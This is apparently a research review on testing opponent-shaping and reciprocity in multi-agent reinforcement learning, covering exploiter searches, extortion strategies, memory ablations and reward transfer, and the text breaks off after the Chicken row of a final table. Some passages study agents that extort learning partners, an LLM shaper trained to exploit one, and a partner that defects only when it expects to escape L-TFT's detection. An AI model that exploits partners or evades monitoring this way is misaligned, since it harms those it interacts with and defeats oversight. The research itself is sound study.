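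Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used this method to test DUOS, a learned rule that changes an agent's policy after each match. They therefore froze the rule rather than the policy. For each test in the matrix games, they trained a new exploiter for 300 iterations, then measured its returns in 1,024 new sequences of 100 matches. The exploiter could read the agent's current policy before every match. If each iteration used as much play as those in the paper's main training, training one exploiter took at least 600,000 such sequences.

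In the prisoner's dilemma, their measure of exploitability subtracts what tit-for-tat earns against the same rule, rather than what an always-cooperating partner earns. Tit-for-tat can earn more than constant cooperation against an agent that sometimes defects, so their measure can differ from the gap defined above.

Lee and colleagues used two kinds of exploiter during training in the coin game. One had a memory and could read the agent's action probabilities for 16 fixed board positions, while the other had no memory and learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. Using different kinds makes sense because they are likely to miss different exploits.

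An exploiter normally has to be retrained for every agent. BRS avoids this during training by using a network called the detective, which learns to respond to many different agents. Before each move, the detective runs 16 simulations of the current agent's behavior over the next four steps and uses the results as input. Training an agent and its detective took 48 hours on one graphics processor.

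| | Tree search | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the agent | A copy that can restart from any position, with its memory | Many games against it |
| Access to the game | A simulator that can save and restore positions | New episodes on demand |
| Main cost | Simulations before every move | A training run for each agent tested |
| Common reasons for missing an exploit | Too few simulations, or poor assumptions about the search's own later moves | Training settles on a poor policy |

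### What a failed search shows

An opponent's average return against the agent, measured over enough new games, is a lower bound on the best return any opponent could get. If the opponent earns more than an always-cooperating partner would, the agent is exploitable, however the tester found that opponent. If no tested opponent earns more, a better search might still find one that does, so this is strong evidence against exploitability only if the search was thorough.

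A failed search for an exploit is more convincing if the same search can find a known one. Melting Pot's first reciprocating partner provides a test because it tolerates two thefts in every 150 steps. A good search should learn to take two coins and then wait. If it always cooperates or keeps setting off the punishment, it probably isn't good enough to test a trained network.

The tester should run several searches and report the most successful one, measured on new games because luck probably raised its score in the games used to choose it. Chance also limits how small a gap the test can detect. With 32 games for each pair, the error can be about 0.03 points per step on one average and about 0.04 on the difference between two averages. The 0.04 error is twice the value of an unpunished theft at the end of a game, so the test could miss a gain of that size.

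### How tree search exploited POLA

Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested BRS and POLA agents against Monte Carlo tree search on the 3×3 board. The search always cooperated with BRS agents, and both players earned close to what two scripted cooperators earn. Against POLA agents, the search defected and so earned more than an always-cooperating partner did.

The POLA result demonstrates a positive gap, while the BRS result shows only that the search failed to find one. That failure is fairly informative because the same search succeeded against POLA. BRS agents had also trained against the detective rather than this search, so they hadn't simply learned to handle the opponent used in the test. The self-play and always-defect tests that Zhao and colleagues ran in 2022 could not have revealed the exploit against POLA.

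POLA had nevertheless lost less than BRS to always-defect. Records of games between the two kinds of agent help explain this. They give the following probabilities of cooperating:

| Situation | POLA | BRS |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the game | 56% | 99.6% |
| After the other agent cooperated | 87% | 99% |
| After the other agent defected | 13.5% | 26% |
| After the other agent defected while this agent cooperated | 69% | 16% |

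POLA's figures in the last two rows differ because its response to a defection depended on what POLA itself had just done. When BRS defected against a cooperating POLA agent, POLA usually kept cooperating. Its overall rate of cooperation after BRS defected can be as low as 13.5% only if POLA was already defecting in at least four fifths of those cases and rarely cooperated after them.

Against an always-defect partner, POLA probably falls into mutual defection quickly, then stays there and loses little. A selective partner can steal one coin while POLA is cooperating and then return to cooperation, usually without being punished. POLA can therefore punish a constant defector harder than BRS does, yet be worse at deterring a selective one.

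POLA defected on the next turn after 31% of these isolated thefts, which is just below the threshold of a third of a coin even if the thefts caused all of those defections. Subtracting the 13% of turns on which it defected after cooperation leaves about 0.18 extra defections per theft. The same calculation for BRS gives 0.84 − 0.01 = 0.83. This rough check counts only the next turn, so it misses any later retaliation. Both players can also collect the same coin on this board, which raises the threshold to as much as a half, but POLA is still below it and BRS above it.

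POLA's figure rests on a small sample of 72 such defections, of which it retaliated after 22, while BRS retaliated after 798 of 950. The paper says these counts come from 32 games, but POLA would then have stolen about 30 of BRS's coins per game, more than could plausibly appear in 50 steps. The counts probably cover 32 games for each of the 18 pairs of training seeds, or 576 games, in which case BRS defected against a cooperating POLA agent only about once in eight games. BRS's defections also arose in ordinary play, so some may have been delayed retaliation for an earlier theft, and POLA may have learned to accept such retaliation.

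The six POLA seeds were also exploitable for different reasons. Always cooperating wasn't the best response to any of them, but the search took advantage of only the four that cooperated with themselves. The other two earned at least as much as the search, though their returns show that they and the search weren't cooperating. In terms of the earlier table, the four resemble tit-for-two-tats and the two are closer to always defect, so the average gap across all six would describe neither group well.

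Aghajohari and colleagues attribute POLA's weakness to its training, in which each agent considers only a few steps of its opponent's learning. An opponent that optimises for much longer can find exploits that don't appear within those few steps.

### Extortion

An agent with a gap of zero may still take an unfair share. An extortioner's partner, for example, does best by cooperating, but the extortioner keeps most of the gains.

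William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies of this kind for the iterated prisoner's dilemma in 2012. Their zero-determinant strategies force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the partner does. For the extortionate ones it is

s_A − P = χ (s_B − P),

where s_A is the agent's average, s_B is the partner's and P is the payoff for mutual defection. If χ is 1, the players gain equally. If χ is 3, the agent gains three times as much as its partner.

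Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, give the probabilities of cooperating that produce this relation. With payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting and −1 for being exploited, they are:

| Previous round | Probability of cooperating | χ = 1, φ = 1/3 | χ = 3, φ = 1/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
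| Both cooperated | 1 − φ(χ − 1) | 1 | 5/7 |
| Only the partner defected | 1 − φ(1 + 2χ) | 0 | 0 |
| Only the agent defected | φ(χ + 2) | 1 | 5/7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant φ sets how strongly the agent responds and can be at most 1/(1 + 2χ). The column for χ = 1 describes tit-for-tat. In the column for χ = 3, the agent cooperates with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates averages 5/7 − 2/7 = 3/7, and the agent averages 5/7 + 4/7 = 9/7.

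No partner can get more than 3/7 from this agent in the long run. Cooperating lowers the partner's payoff by 1 point in the current round and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 2 × 5/7, or about 1.43, so the partner always does better by cooperating. The gap is zero, as it is for tit-for-tat. However, two copies of the agent eventually fall into mutual defection and stay there.

#### BRS without self-play

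Training against a best-responding partner can encourage extortion, because such a partner accepts any terms that beat the alternatives. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate five times and defect at the end, which gives the agent 4 points and the partner 7. If the agent instead plays suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection, the partner still cooperates five times, but each player earns 5, so the agent gets 1 point more than before and the partner gets 2 fewer. When Aghajohari and colleagues removed self-play from BRS training, their agents learned suspicious tit-for-tat. A version trained with exactly calculated returns learned a policy resembling zero-determinant extortion.

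In the coin game, the agents trained without self-play earned a high return against tree search. The search had to cooperate a lot to get a little cooperation back, and it earned considerably less than it did against ordinary BRS agents, but still more than a partner that always defected would have earned.

Self-play therefore partly explains why ordinary BRS agents offer fairer terms. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that, in symmetric games, their self-play update is equivalent to training both players on the sum of their rewards. Self-play seems to have mattered less for LOQA. LOQA agents trained without it cooperated less with themselves and lost more to always-defect, but the researchers describe self-play as helpful rather than essential.

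#### How closely learned policies match extortion

Meulemans and colleagues trained agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma to earn as much as possible while naive learners adapted to them. To compare the resulting policies with extortion, they looked for the values of χ and φ that brought the four formulas closest to each agent's four probabilities, and measured the remaining squared error. The fit was good for the policies learned from 64 training seeds, but not for 64 policies chosen at random.

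A good fit alone doesn't establish extortion, because tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies and would fit perfectly. The fitted value of χ matters more than the error, because the agent takes the larger share only when χ is above 1. Random policies are also easy to beat as a comparison, because they cooperate half the time on average after mutual defection, where the formula gives zero. The returns are better evidence, because the agents gained more than the learners they had drawn into cooperating. An exact match was unlikely, because the formulas are for a game without discounting and the agents were trained to maximise returns over the partner's whole learning process.

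#### Self-play and the split of gains

Self-play can expose extortion, since two extortioners cooperate poorly with each other. But a low self-play score could also come from unconditional defection. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated when they looked a few learning steps ahead, but earned little against each other when they looked 20 steps ahead. The researchers then froze one of the 20-step policies and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms, which it would have had no reason to do against an unconditional defector.

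A high self-play score doesn't rule out extortion either. Some agents cooperate with agents of the same type but exploit others, particularly those that are still learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, Lee and colleagues report that DUOS agents cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds, but in only 16.4% against a naive learner, which cooperated in 92.9%.

The tester therefore also needs to compare both players' returns when the partner plays its best response. Each player's gain is its return minus what it would earn if both players always defected, and the agent's gain divided by the partner's corresponds to χ. A ratio near 1 is consistent with reciprocity. When tree search played against BRS, both returns were close to the cooperative level, so the ratio was about 1. A ratio well above 1, together with a gap near zero, points to extortion.

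In the coin game, an agent can take an unequal share of the reward even when its own-colour rate doesn't look low. Suppose the partner always cooperates and the agent takes one in five of the partner's coins. With N coins of each colour, the agent earns 1.2N and the partner 0.4N, a ratio of 3, although 83% of the agent's pickups are its own colour.

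## Separating memory, visible clues and learning

An agent may take more of its partner's coins after a defection without remembering the defection. The positions of the players and coins may reveal it, in which case an agent with no memory could respond too. If the agent is still learning, the defection may also have changed its weights, so that it plays differently in later episodes.

The tester can find out which of these happened by removing them one at a time, first freezing the weights, then also clearing the agent's memory between episodes, and finally clearing it at every step. The table shows whether the agent can still respond to a new defection.

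| How the defection reaches the agent's behaviour | Weights frozen | Memory also cleared between episodes | Memory also cleared at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through changes to its weights | No | No | No |
| Through memory of earlier episodes | Yes | No | No |
| Through memory of the current episode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Through the present board | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What the board gives away

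Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that agents can't maintain cooperation in the coin game without memory, because the current state contains no information about what the partner did earlier. Khan and colleagues found that in their version of the game, the current state often does contain this information.

In their example, both players and a coin share one square. The game has one coin of each colour, and a collected coin reappears in the same colour on a random square at the next step. A player collects any coin on the square where it ends its move, so a coin under a player has only just appeared there. Since both players are on that square, they must have collected the coin together. If the coin is red, blue has therefore just defected.

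The only exception is a rare one at the start of an episode, when the players and a coin may land on the same square by chance. Khan and colleagues put the probability at 0.12%. If the starting positions are independent, as Lee and colleagues describe them for the same code, it should be 1 in 81, or about 1.2%, for any one coin.

The clue is also rare. After a joint pickup, the coin lands under the players only one time in nine, and a partner that steals a coin alone never produces this overlap. A coin under just one player shows that somebody collected a coin of that colour, but not which player did. An agent that relied on these overlaps would therefore miss most defections. It might also use weaker clues, such as a partner standing next to the agent's coin and far from its own, but then it may be responding to an upcoming theft rather than a past one.

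The more important evidence comes from the Good Shepherd (GS), an earlier shaping method whose agent has no memory. Against naive learners in the coin game, GS earned 5.44 points per episode and Shaper earned 4.63.

The difference of 0.81 between GS and Shaper is probably due to chance. Khan and colleagues label the uncertainties, 0.61 for GS and 0.66 for Shaper, as standard deviations, but a mean and a median can't differ by more than one standard deviation, and GS's differ by 0.96 and Shaper's by 1.17. If the uncertainties are standard errors instead, the difference between the two agents has a standard error of about 0.9. When the partners had 5,000 episodes to learn, the returns were 5.38 and 5.21. Khan and colleagues describe the two methods' results as comparable.

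A memoryless agent can therefore earn as much as Shaper in this game, but its return doesn't show that it inferred past defections from the board. One test would be to stop coins from reappearing under players and see whether GS earns less. This would remove the clearest clue and barely change the rest of the game.

### How much the game version matters

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the rules. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version, the 5×5 board holds at most one coin. After a pickup, a new coin of random colour appears in about 10 steps, and by then both players have usually moved away from where the last one was. An empty board shows that somebody took a coin, but not who took it or what colour it was. Their claim is therefore close to correct for their own game, but it fails for the two-coin version.

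Zhao and colleagues' version, which has one coin at a time and alternates colours, falls between the two. A blue coin on the board means that the last coin was red, so either the red agent collected it or its partner stole it. The red agent can't tell which from the board, but it only has to remember whether it took the last coin. With random colours, it would also have to remember that coin's colour.

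Alternation can also reverse the meaning of the shared square. If new coins may land under the players, a red coin there has replaced a blue one, so the red player was the defector. An agent trained on one version could therefore misidentify the defector in the other.

Khan and colleagues also compared GS with Shaper in two larger grid games in which agents see only part of the board. The agents collect two types of coin, which determine how they play a matrix game when they meet. GS earned 16.16 to Shaper's 22.44 in the version based on the prisoner's dilemma. In the version based on matching pennies, where one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ, GS earned 0.00 and Shaper 0.14. Memory therefore seems to help more in these games than in the coin game. The researchers randomised the positions of the coins because they had found evidence that agents could otherwise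 solve the prisoner's dilemma version without memory.

### Clearing or removing the memory

Khan and colleagues published a test of clearing memory, but only in matrix games. They trained a version of Shaper whose recurrent memory resets between episodes. In matching pennies with two rounds per episode, ordinary Shaper earned 0.5 per round and the version with resets earned 0. With 100 rounds per episode, both earned 0.5. Longer episodes evidently let the agent work out its partner's current policy without remembering earlier episodes.

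Because this version trained with the resets, the result shows what an agent can learn without memory of earlier episodes, but not how much an agent that already has this memory relies on it. To test that reliance in the coin game, the tester can clear a trained agent's memory just after its partner steals a coin. If the extra mismatched pickups disappear, the response depended on memory, but if they remain, the agent is probably responding to the board.

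Clearing the memory can change behaviour for other reasons. Shaper normally starts with an empty memory only when it meets a new partner that has barely begun to learn, so clearing it mid-game may make Shaper treat a familiar partner as a beginner. The tester should therefore also clear the memory in the quiet branch, where no theft has occurred, and compare the two branches. In the game with two coins, the pairing of a mid-game board with an empty memory shouldn't be new to the network, because episodes start from random positions and the agent will have met most arrangements with an empty memory.

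The other published comparison, between Shaper and GS, comes close to testing Shaper with its memory removed. But GS is a different method, trained separately, with a much smaller network (688 parameters to Shaper's 2,272). Its return shows that an agent can do well without memory, but Shaper may still depend on its memory.

Removing a recurrent network doesn't always remove all memory. Lerer and Peysakhovich's Pong agents, for example, had no recurrent layer, but their input included the difference between successive frames, which showed what had just moved. The tester should check the inputs for previous frames, last actions and pickup counts.

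### Swapping one memory for another

The most direct test keeps the board fixed and changes only what the agent remembers. This removes a problem with staged provocations, which leave the players and coins in different places afterwards. The procedure proposed here for the coin game is:

1. Freeze the agent's weights and write two histories of the same length that end on the same board. In one, the partner collects only its own coins. In the other, it takes the agent's.
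2. Give the agent the same sequence of moves in both histories, so that they don't differ in what the agent itself did.
3. Feed each history to the network and save the memory it produces.
4. Load each memory in turn on the same test board and read the probability that the agent steps onto its partner's coin.
5. Repeat this on many boards and average the difference.

A 3×3 board with two players and two coins has only 9⁴ = 6,561 arrangements, so the tester can try every one that can occur in play. The tester doesn't need to play a game after loading the memory, so a partner's later moves can't affect the result.

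In an invented example, an agent can reach either coin in one step. It moves to its partner's coin 8% of the time with the cooperative memory and 40% of the time with the defecting memory. The board is the same in both cases, so the difference of 32 percentage points must come from the memory.

The agent may still remember only its losses, not who caused them. As in staged provocations, the tester can check for this by adding a third history in which the agent's coins vanish without anyone taking them. The tester should also swap memories between two different cooperative histories, because loading an unfamiliar memory might itself change the agent's behaviour.

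The amTFT agent is a useful check on the procedure. Its neural networks take only the board as input, and its memory of the partner consists of two numbers, the running total of the partner's gains and the number of punishment steps left. Moving these numbers from a punishing copy of the agent to a cooperating one should make the second copy punish too. If the test can't detect this change, it probably won't detect subtler effects of memory in a recurrent network.

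### Agents that adapt without changing their weights

Freezing an agent's weights doesn't stop it from adapting if its memory carries over between episodes. Khan and colleagues showed this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with a partner that stopped learning after two episodes. The agent, Shaper, already had fixed weights, but it adapted by defecting against partners that had ended up defecting and exploiting those that had ended up cooperating. Its average reward was −0.8 per round, compared with −1.25 for an agent without memory of earlier episodes.

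Lee and colleagues place Shaper in the same group as the agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). These agents act on their own history, and their procedure for adapting is inside the network. An observer who saw such an agent gradually become harsher towards a defector over many episodes might assume that it was updating its weights.

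Memory carried over between episodes makes repeated provocations difficult to interpret. If the tester provokes the agent in one episode and again in the next, the second response may depend on both provocations. Running the second episode twice, once with the memory carried over and once with it cleared, would show how much the first episode affected the response. A paper that reports frozen weights should therefore also report when the agent's memory was cleared.

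### Replaying a learning agent's final policy

When the weights do change, the tester can compare the learning agent with a frozen copy of one of its policies. Lee and colleagues did this with DUOS, a learned rule that updates an agent's policy after each match. The DUOS agent and a naive learner played 50 matches of 20 rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. Both started with random policies and at first cooperated in about half the rounds. By the last match, the naive learner nearly always cooperated, while the DUOS agent seldom did.

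The researchers then restarted the same naive learner from the same initial policy. This time, its partner used the policy DUOS had reached by match 50, kept fixed throughout.

| Measure | DUOS keeps changing | Final policy fixed throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner's cooperation in the last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's reward per round in the last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS's reward per round over all matches | 3.96 | 1.42 |
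| Naive learner's reward per round over all matches | 0.90 | 1.15 |

DUOS's final policy would not have led the naive learner to cooperate, so its earlier policies must have done so. The final policy then exploited that cooperation. This is good evidence that the changes in DUOS's policy mattered, and the researchers describe it as consistent with opponent shaping.

This result is quite different from that of an earlier experiment with amTFT. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a selfish learner in the coin game against a fixed amTFT agent, and the learner came to cooperate. When trained against a fixed unconditional cooperator, the learner came to exploit it. amTFT could influence the learner without changing its rule, because the rule already included retaliation within each game. With DUOS, the influence came from changes between matches.

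The DUOS replay doesn't show that those changes were retaliation. DUOS may have rewarded cooperation without punishing defection, or it may have gone through much the same sequence of policies with any naive learner. To test the second possibility, the researcher could record the 50 policies DUOS used with one learner and play them in the same order against another learner that starts from a different policy. If the new learner cooperates just as much, DUOS didn't need to respond to the individual partner. If it cooperates much less, DUOS's responses to its partner probably mattered. The new learner needs a different starting policy because these naive learners calculate their updates exactly, so the original learner would repeat what it did before.

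In the coin game, DUOS did not shape its partners. Its learning rule could only scale an ordinary learning update, with a separate multiplier for each combination of the two players' last pickups. The multipliers all ended up between 0.99 and 1.00, so DUOS learned almost exactly like a plain reinforcement learner. Lee and colleagues think the restricted form of the rule was probably responsible. DUOS still earned 0.230 per step against a naive learner that earned −0.216, so an agent can do much better than its partner without shaping it.

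### Partners that never get to the coins

Khan and colleagues saw skilled agents take every coin, leaving a new learner too little reward to discover what to do. A skilled agent's high return against a novice may therefore reflect its speed more than any response to the novice's behaviour. Lerer and Peysakhovich had also seen new agents learn much more slowly against a skilled defector because it took coins so quickly.

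To address this problem, Khan and colleagues changed the learner's view so that it always appeared at the centre of the board, which helped it learn against skilled opponents. They then checked that it could collect about as many coins as a learner trained beside a stationary partner.

In a control with pre-trained partners, two naive learners first trained together, and then one stayed fixed while a new learner trained against it. The fixed agent earned 0.70 points per episode and the new learner −0.30. Shaper earned 4.63 and its partners −3.35, so ordinary skill at collecting coins does not seem to explain Shaper's return. The control does less to rule out the possibility that Shaper specifically learned to keep its partner away from coins, because the fixed agent's training didn't reward it for hindering a new learner over many episodes. Counting the coins each learner reached in each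 episode would help settle this.

The same problem may have affected the coin-game tournament that Lee and colleagues ran. Over a lifetime of only 16 episodes, their version of Shaper earned 0.534 per step against a naive learner that earned −0.754. Each episode had 15 rewarded steps, so the learner lost about 11.3 points per episode. By a rough calculation, a player alone on this board could collect about 12 coins per episode, half of them its partner's, and an idle partner would lose 12 points. The learner wasn't completely idle, because Shaper earned only about 8 points per episode instead of 12. But the learner lost nearly as much as an idle partner would, so the score isn't good evidence that Shaper had taught it anything.

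The tester could compare Shaper with a scripted agent that always goes for the nearest coin. If the scripted agent earns as much against the same new learners, speed alone could explain Shaper's result. The tester could also give each learner some practice with coins before the test, though practice with a selfish partner might teach it to defect.

### Retaliating against the way a partner learns

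Some agents are designed to retaliate through learning. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) introduced learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), which punishes a partner for failing to learn cooperatively. Clifton and Riché tested it in the prisoner's dilemma and the coin game, with 20-step episodes.

An L-TFT agent trains one policy to maximise the sum of both players' rewards and another to minimise its partner's reward. It also maintains two models of the partner. One assumes that the partner is learning to maximise the joint reward, with some random exploration, and the other is a flexible model fitted to whatever the partner does. After each episode, the agent compares how well the two models predict the partner's recent actions:

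Δ = average log-likelihood under the cooperative model − average log-likelihood under the flexible model.

To allow for chance, the agent recalculates Δ on many random resamples of its records. In the experiments, it took the 95th percentile of these values and averaged it over recent episodes. If the result was below zero, the agent used its punishment policy for one episode. It also announced the punishment so that another L-TFT agent wouldn't mistake it for defection and retaliate.

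In the coin game, a cooperative partner can often choose between several equally short paths to a coin, so L-TFT could have mistaken an unexpected route for defection, much as Grim does. Clifton and Riché reduced this risk by treating actions of nearly equal estimated value as equivalent.

On average over 10 runs, pairs of L-TFT agents learned to cooperate in both games. The researchers also tried a partner that simulated L-TFT's test and acted selfishly only when it expected to escape detection. This partner also ended up cooperating, which they suggest was because it eventually anticipated punishment.

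A staged one-episode provocation could easily miss this behaviour. L-TFT checks for defection only at the end of an episode, so it can't respond to a theft until the next one, and a single stolen coin may not be enough to trigger punishment. The tester would need a partner that behaves selfishly for many episodes and then returns to cooperative learning. Both the delay before punishment and the time until cooperation resumes should be measured in episodes.

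A tester who freezes L-TFT also needs to specify whether its defection test stops. If the tester fixes the weights of the agent's two policies but leaves the test running, the agent can still switch from cooperation to punishment. If the test stops as well, the agent will keep using whichever policy was active, and may look like an unconditional cooperator or defector.

L-TFT's model of cooperation allows for random exploration, so a tester could also pair L-TFT with each of two learners that steal equally often, one by accident while exploring and the other because it is selfish. L-TFT should punish the selfish learner more. An agent that only counts stolen coins would treat them alike.

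## What a passed test shows about an agent's disposition

A researcher might call an agent a reciprocator if it cooperates with a script that cooperates, retaliates against one that defects, forgives when the defection stops, and gives a trained opponent nothing to gain by stealing. In doing so, the researcher also predicts how the agent would treat partners it has never met. The tests covered only a handful of partners in one game, so their results alone are not enough to support that prediction.

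### Policies that agree on every tested history

An agent might ignore its partner's first three thefts in an episode and retaliate after the fourth. If the tester never steals more than three coins per episode, this agent's record looks just like an unconditional cooperator's. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal the difference, because no episode includes a fourth theft. Such agents are easy to build, as Melting Pot's more tolerant partners show.

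Another agent might play tit-for-tat for the first 45 steps of a 50-step episode and then take every coin it can reach. Selfish training could well produce this, because a partner has little time to punish a late theft. A tester who provokes the agent early and counts its next five pickups would see only tit-for-tat. One or two late thefts would look like occasional slips in an average over the whole episode, but a plot of mismatched pickups by step would show that they come at the end.

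Even 10,000 test games cover only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10³⁰ move sequences open to a partner in a 50-step coin game, so many different policies could produce the same results. Judging which of these policies are more likely requires knowledge from outside the test. For example, networks usually respond similarly to similar inputs, so an agent that retaliated after one, two and five thefts would probably retaliate after four. However, an agent that trained with partners that stole at most three coins is more likely to behave oddly after a fourth theft.

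The iterated prisoner's dilemma largely avoids this problem when the agent remembers only one round, because its five probabilities of cooperating determine how it will treat any partner.

### Wider partner sets and narrower claims

A tester can rule out many of these policies by choosing partners at random. For example, each partner could steal between one and ten coins, with every number equally likely. The agent that tolerates three thefts would then retaliate in 70% of games, and its chance of going ten games without retaliating would be 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.

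Random sampling also lets the tester bound how often the agent would fail. If the agent passes with 300 independently drawn partners, the 3/n bound puts the share of such partners with which it would fail at no more than about 1%. The bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled, so it doesn't cover partners outside it, such as one that steals 11 coins or one that cooperates for 1,000 steps before its first theft.

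Finding rare weaknesses requires an opponent that searches for them, such as one trained to find the best-response gap. But an opponent that maximises its own return will search only for behaviour that benefits it, so it won't search for cases where the agent suddenly turns on a cooperative partner. To find those, the tester could train a second opponent that never takes the agent's coins and is rewarded whenever the agent takes one of the opponent's coins.

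An agent can still have weaknesses after a long search for them. Lee and colleagues put DUOS, their learned update rule, through six rounds of training against exploiters. In matching pennies, this cut a newly trained exploiter's gain from 0.376 to 0.144 per round, so the new exploiter still exploited a weakness that the earlier training had not removed.

Any average over partners also depends on which partners are included. In the coin-game tournament that Lee and colleagues ran, DUOS averaged 0.048 per step over four kinds of partner, but −0.087 without the weakest of the four. Readers would conclude that the same agent usually gains from the game or usually loses, depending on which figure they saw.

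A claim is safer when it states its limits, such as "In 50-step games on a 3×3 board, this frozen agent retaliated within five coins against at least 95% of partners drawn from this distribution." That is much less than most people mean by a disposition, but another laboratory could check it.

### Conduct and motive

Researchers often want to know why an agent retaliates as well as whether it does. A motive, in the sense used here, is the goal that explains an act. Three agents could each take a partner's coin after losing one of their own, for different reasons:

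- **Imitation.** The imitator of Eccles and colleagues takes a coin back because its reward favours matching its partner's recent defections.
- **Learned punishment.** Training can also reward retaliation directly, as in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, which introduced an agent called Reciprocator.
- **Plain reward-seeking.** An opponent shaper may punish theft because partners that learn to cooperate bring it more reward later. A simpler selfish agent may take the coin just because it is worth a point.

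Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how much each player's actions have helped or hurt the other. Write I for the effect of the partner's latest action on Reciprocator's expected return, and J for the effect of Reciprocator's action on the partner's. Both are measured against what the acting player would have done on average. The balance and the extra reward are

B(t) = B(t − 1) + I(t) − J(t)

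reward(t) = B(t − 1) × J(t).

This rough example counts only the immediate loss from a theft and ignores the correction for average behaviour. The balance starts at 0, and a theft by the partner lowers it to −2. If Reciprocator then takes one of the partner's coins, J is −2 and the extra reward is (−2) × (−2) = 4, on top of the usual 1 point for the coin. The balance returns to −2 + 2 = 0. An unprovoked theft from a balance of 0 earns no extra reward and raises the balance to 2, so a second one brings an extra reward of 2 × (−2) = −4.

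The imitator and Reciprocator may retaliate in the same way right after a theft, but their rewards differ after a delay. After 100 steps, a defection in the imitator's record keeps only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of its weight, while Reciprocator's balance doesn't fade. A tester could provoke each agent, keep the board empty for 100 steps and then offer it one of the partner's coins. If the trained networks' behavior closely matches their rewards, only Reciprocator should still retaliate. But the networks may not retain information for 100 steps, so a failure to retaliate wouldn't show which reward an agent was trained on.

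#### Whether motive helps to predict play

There is a strong argument that knowing a frozen agent's motive doesn't help predict its play. Reward no longer changes the agent's policy, which gives its action probabilities after every possible history, and a partner can affect the agent only through what it observes. Two agents with the same policy will therefore behave identically with every partner in that game, even if one was trained to punish and the other to earn points, and a partner's best response to both is the same. On this view, a researcher who wants to predict play should test more histories rather than investigate motive.

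The argument is sound if the researcher knows the whole policy. In the coin game, the researcher knows only a sample of it and has to guess the rest. Knowing what the agent learned to pursue can improve that guess. For example, an agent that punishes only to teach its partner might stop punishing once the partner can no longer learn. Shaper similarly changed its play in the prisoner's dilemma after its partner stopped learning.

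Motive matters more if the agent keeps learning, because its reward keeps changing its policy. Two agents with identical policies but different rewards could behave differently after another week of training with the same partner. Motive can also matter for agents that receive the payoffs as input. A frozen coin-game network that observes only the board can't respond to a change in what coins are worth. If a tester doubles every payoff, the network will pick up the same coins as before, so the tester learns nothing about its motive.

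### Cooperation after the rewards change

Altmann and colleagues studied methods in which agents reward or penalise one another. They changed the game's payoffs while the agents were still learning, but the game almost always remained a social dilemma. The comparison between two of these methods, MATE and DRIVE, is the most useful here.

MATE agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. Two cooperators each gain 2x from the exchange. When one player exploits the other, the exploiter loses x and the victim gains x. Cooperation is then at least as good as defection against either kind of partner if

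x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3},

where T, R, P and S are the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs. With payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, the token must be worth at least 1. Here is what a MATE player with a token of exactly 1 earns, before and after all the game's payoffs grow tenfold:

| Player's move and partner's move | Original payoffs | Payoffs × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with a cooperator | −1 + 2 = 1 | −10 + 2 = −8 |
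| Defect against a cooperator | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Cooperate with a defector | −3 + 1 = −2 | −30 + 1 = −29 |
| Defect against a defector | −2 | −20 |

Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the dilemma, but it makes the token too small, so defection earns the higher reward in both cases. DRIVE avoids this by having agents exchange differences in reward, which grow with the payoffs. When one player exploits the other, the exchange in effect swaps T and S, so the exploiter ends up with the victim's payoff.

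In the ordinary two-player coin game, MATE and DRIVE had the highest own-colour rates of the methods that Altmann and colleagues compared. When the payoffs changed during training, MATE's cooperation fell sharply. DRIVE's was largely unaffected, except under a schedule that repeatedly shrank the payoffs almost to zero, where it dipped and then recovered. The results cover 20 runs of each method. The two methods looked about equally cooperative in the ordinary game, which therefore didn't show that MATE's cooperation depended more on stable payoffs.

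These experiments don't test how a frozen agent would respond to a defector. DRIVE also depends on partners taking part in the exchange. Altmann and colleagues note that if no agent does, learning goes back to normal and mutual defection becomes possible again.

The behavior of language-model agents similarly depends on their reward. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to influence a learning partner in matrix games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10, compared with 1.00 each for two naive learners. They then raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation above anything it could earn by exploiting its partner. New shapers trained with these payoffs reached mutual cooperation, earning 5.88 to their partners' 2.86. The training method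 was the same in both cases, so a label such as "exploitative" describes the method and reward together.

The researchers also report that rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs moved the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. An agent rewarded this way can therefore be the easiest to exploit, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's unconditional cooperator was in the coin game.

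#### Using one trained rule with new payoffs

Lee and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They trained DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma and then used the same frozen rule in two other matrix games. In Chicken, each player does best by going straight while the other swerves, but both do worst if neither swerves. In Stag Hunt, both do best by hunting stag together, but hunting hare is safer. The rule reads its own payoffs, so it can respond to the change. These are average rewards per round:

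| Game | Payoff if both cooperate | DUOS with another DUOS | DUOS against a naive learner | Naive learner against DUOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2.93 | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2.92 | 3.51 | 1.74 |
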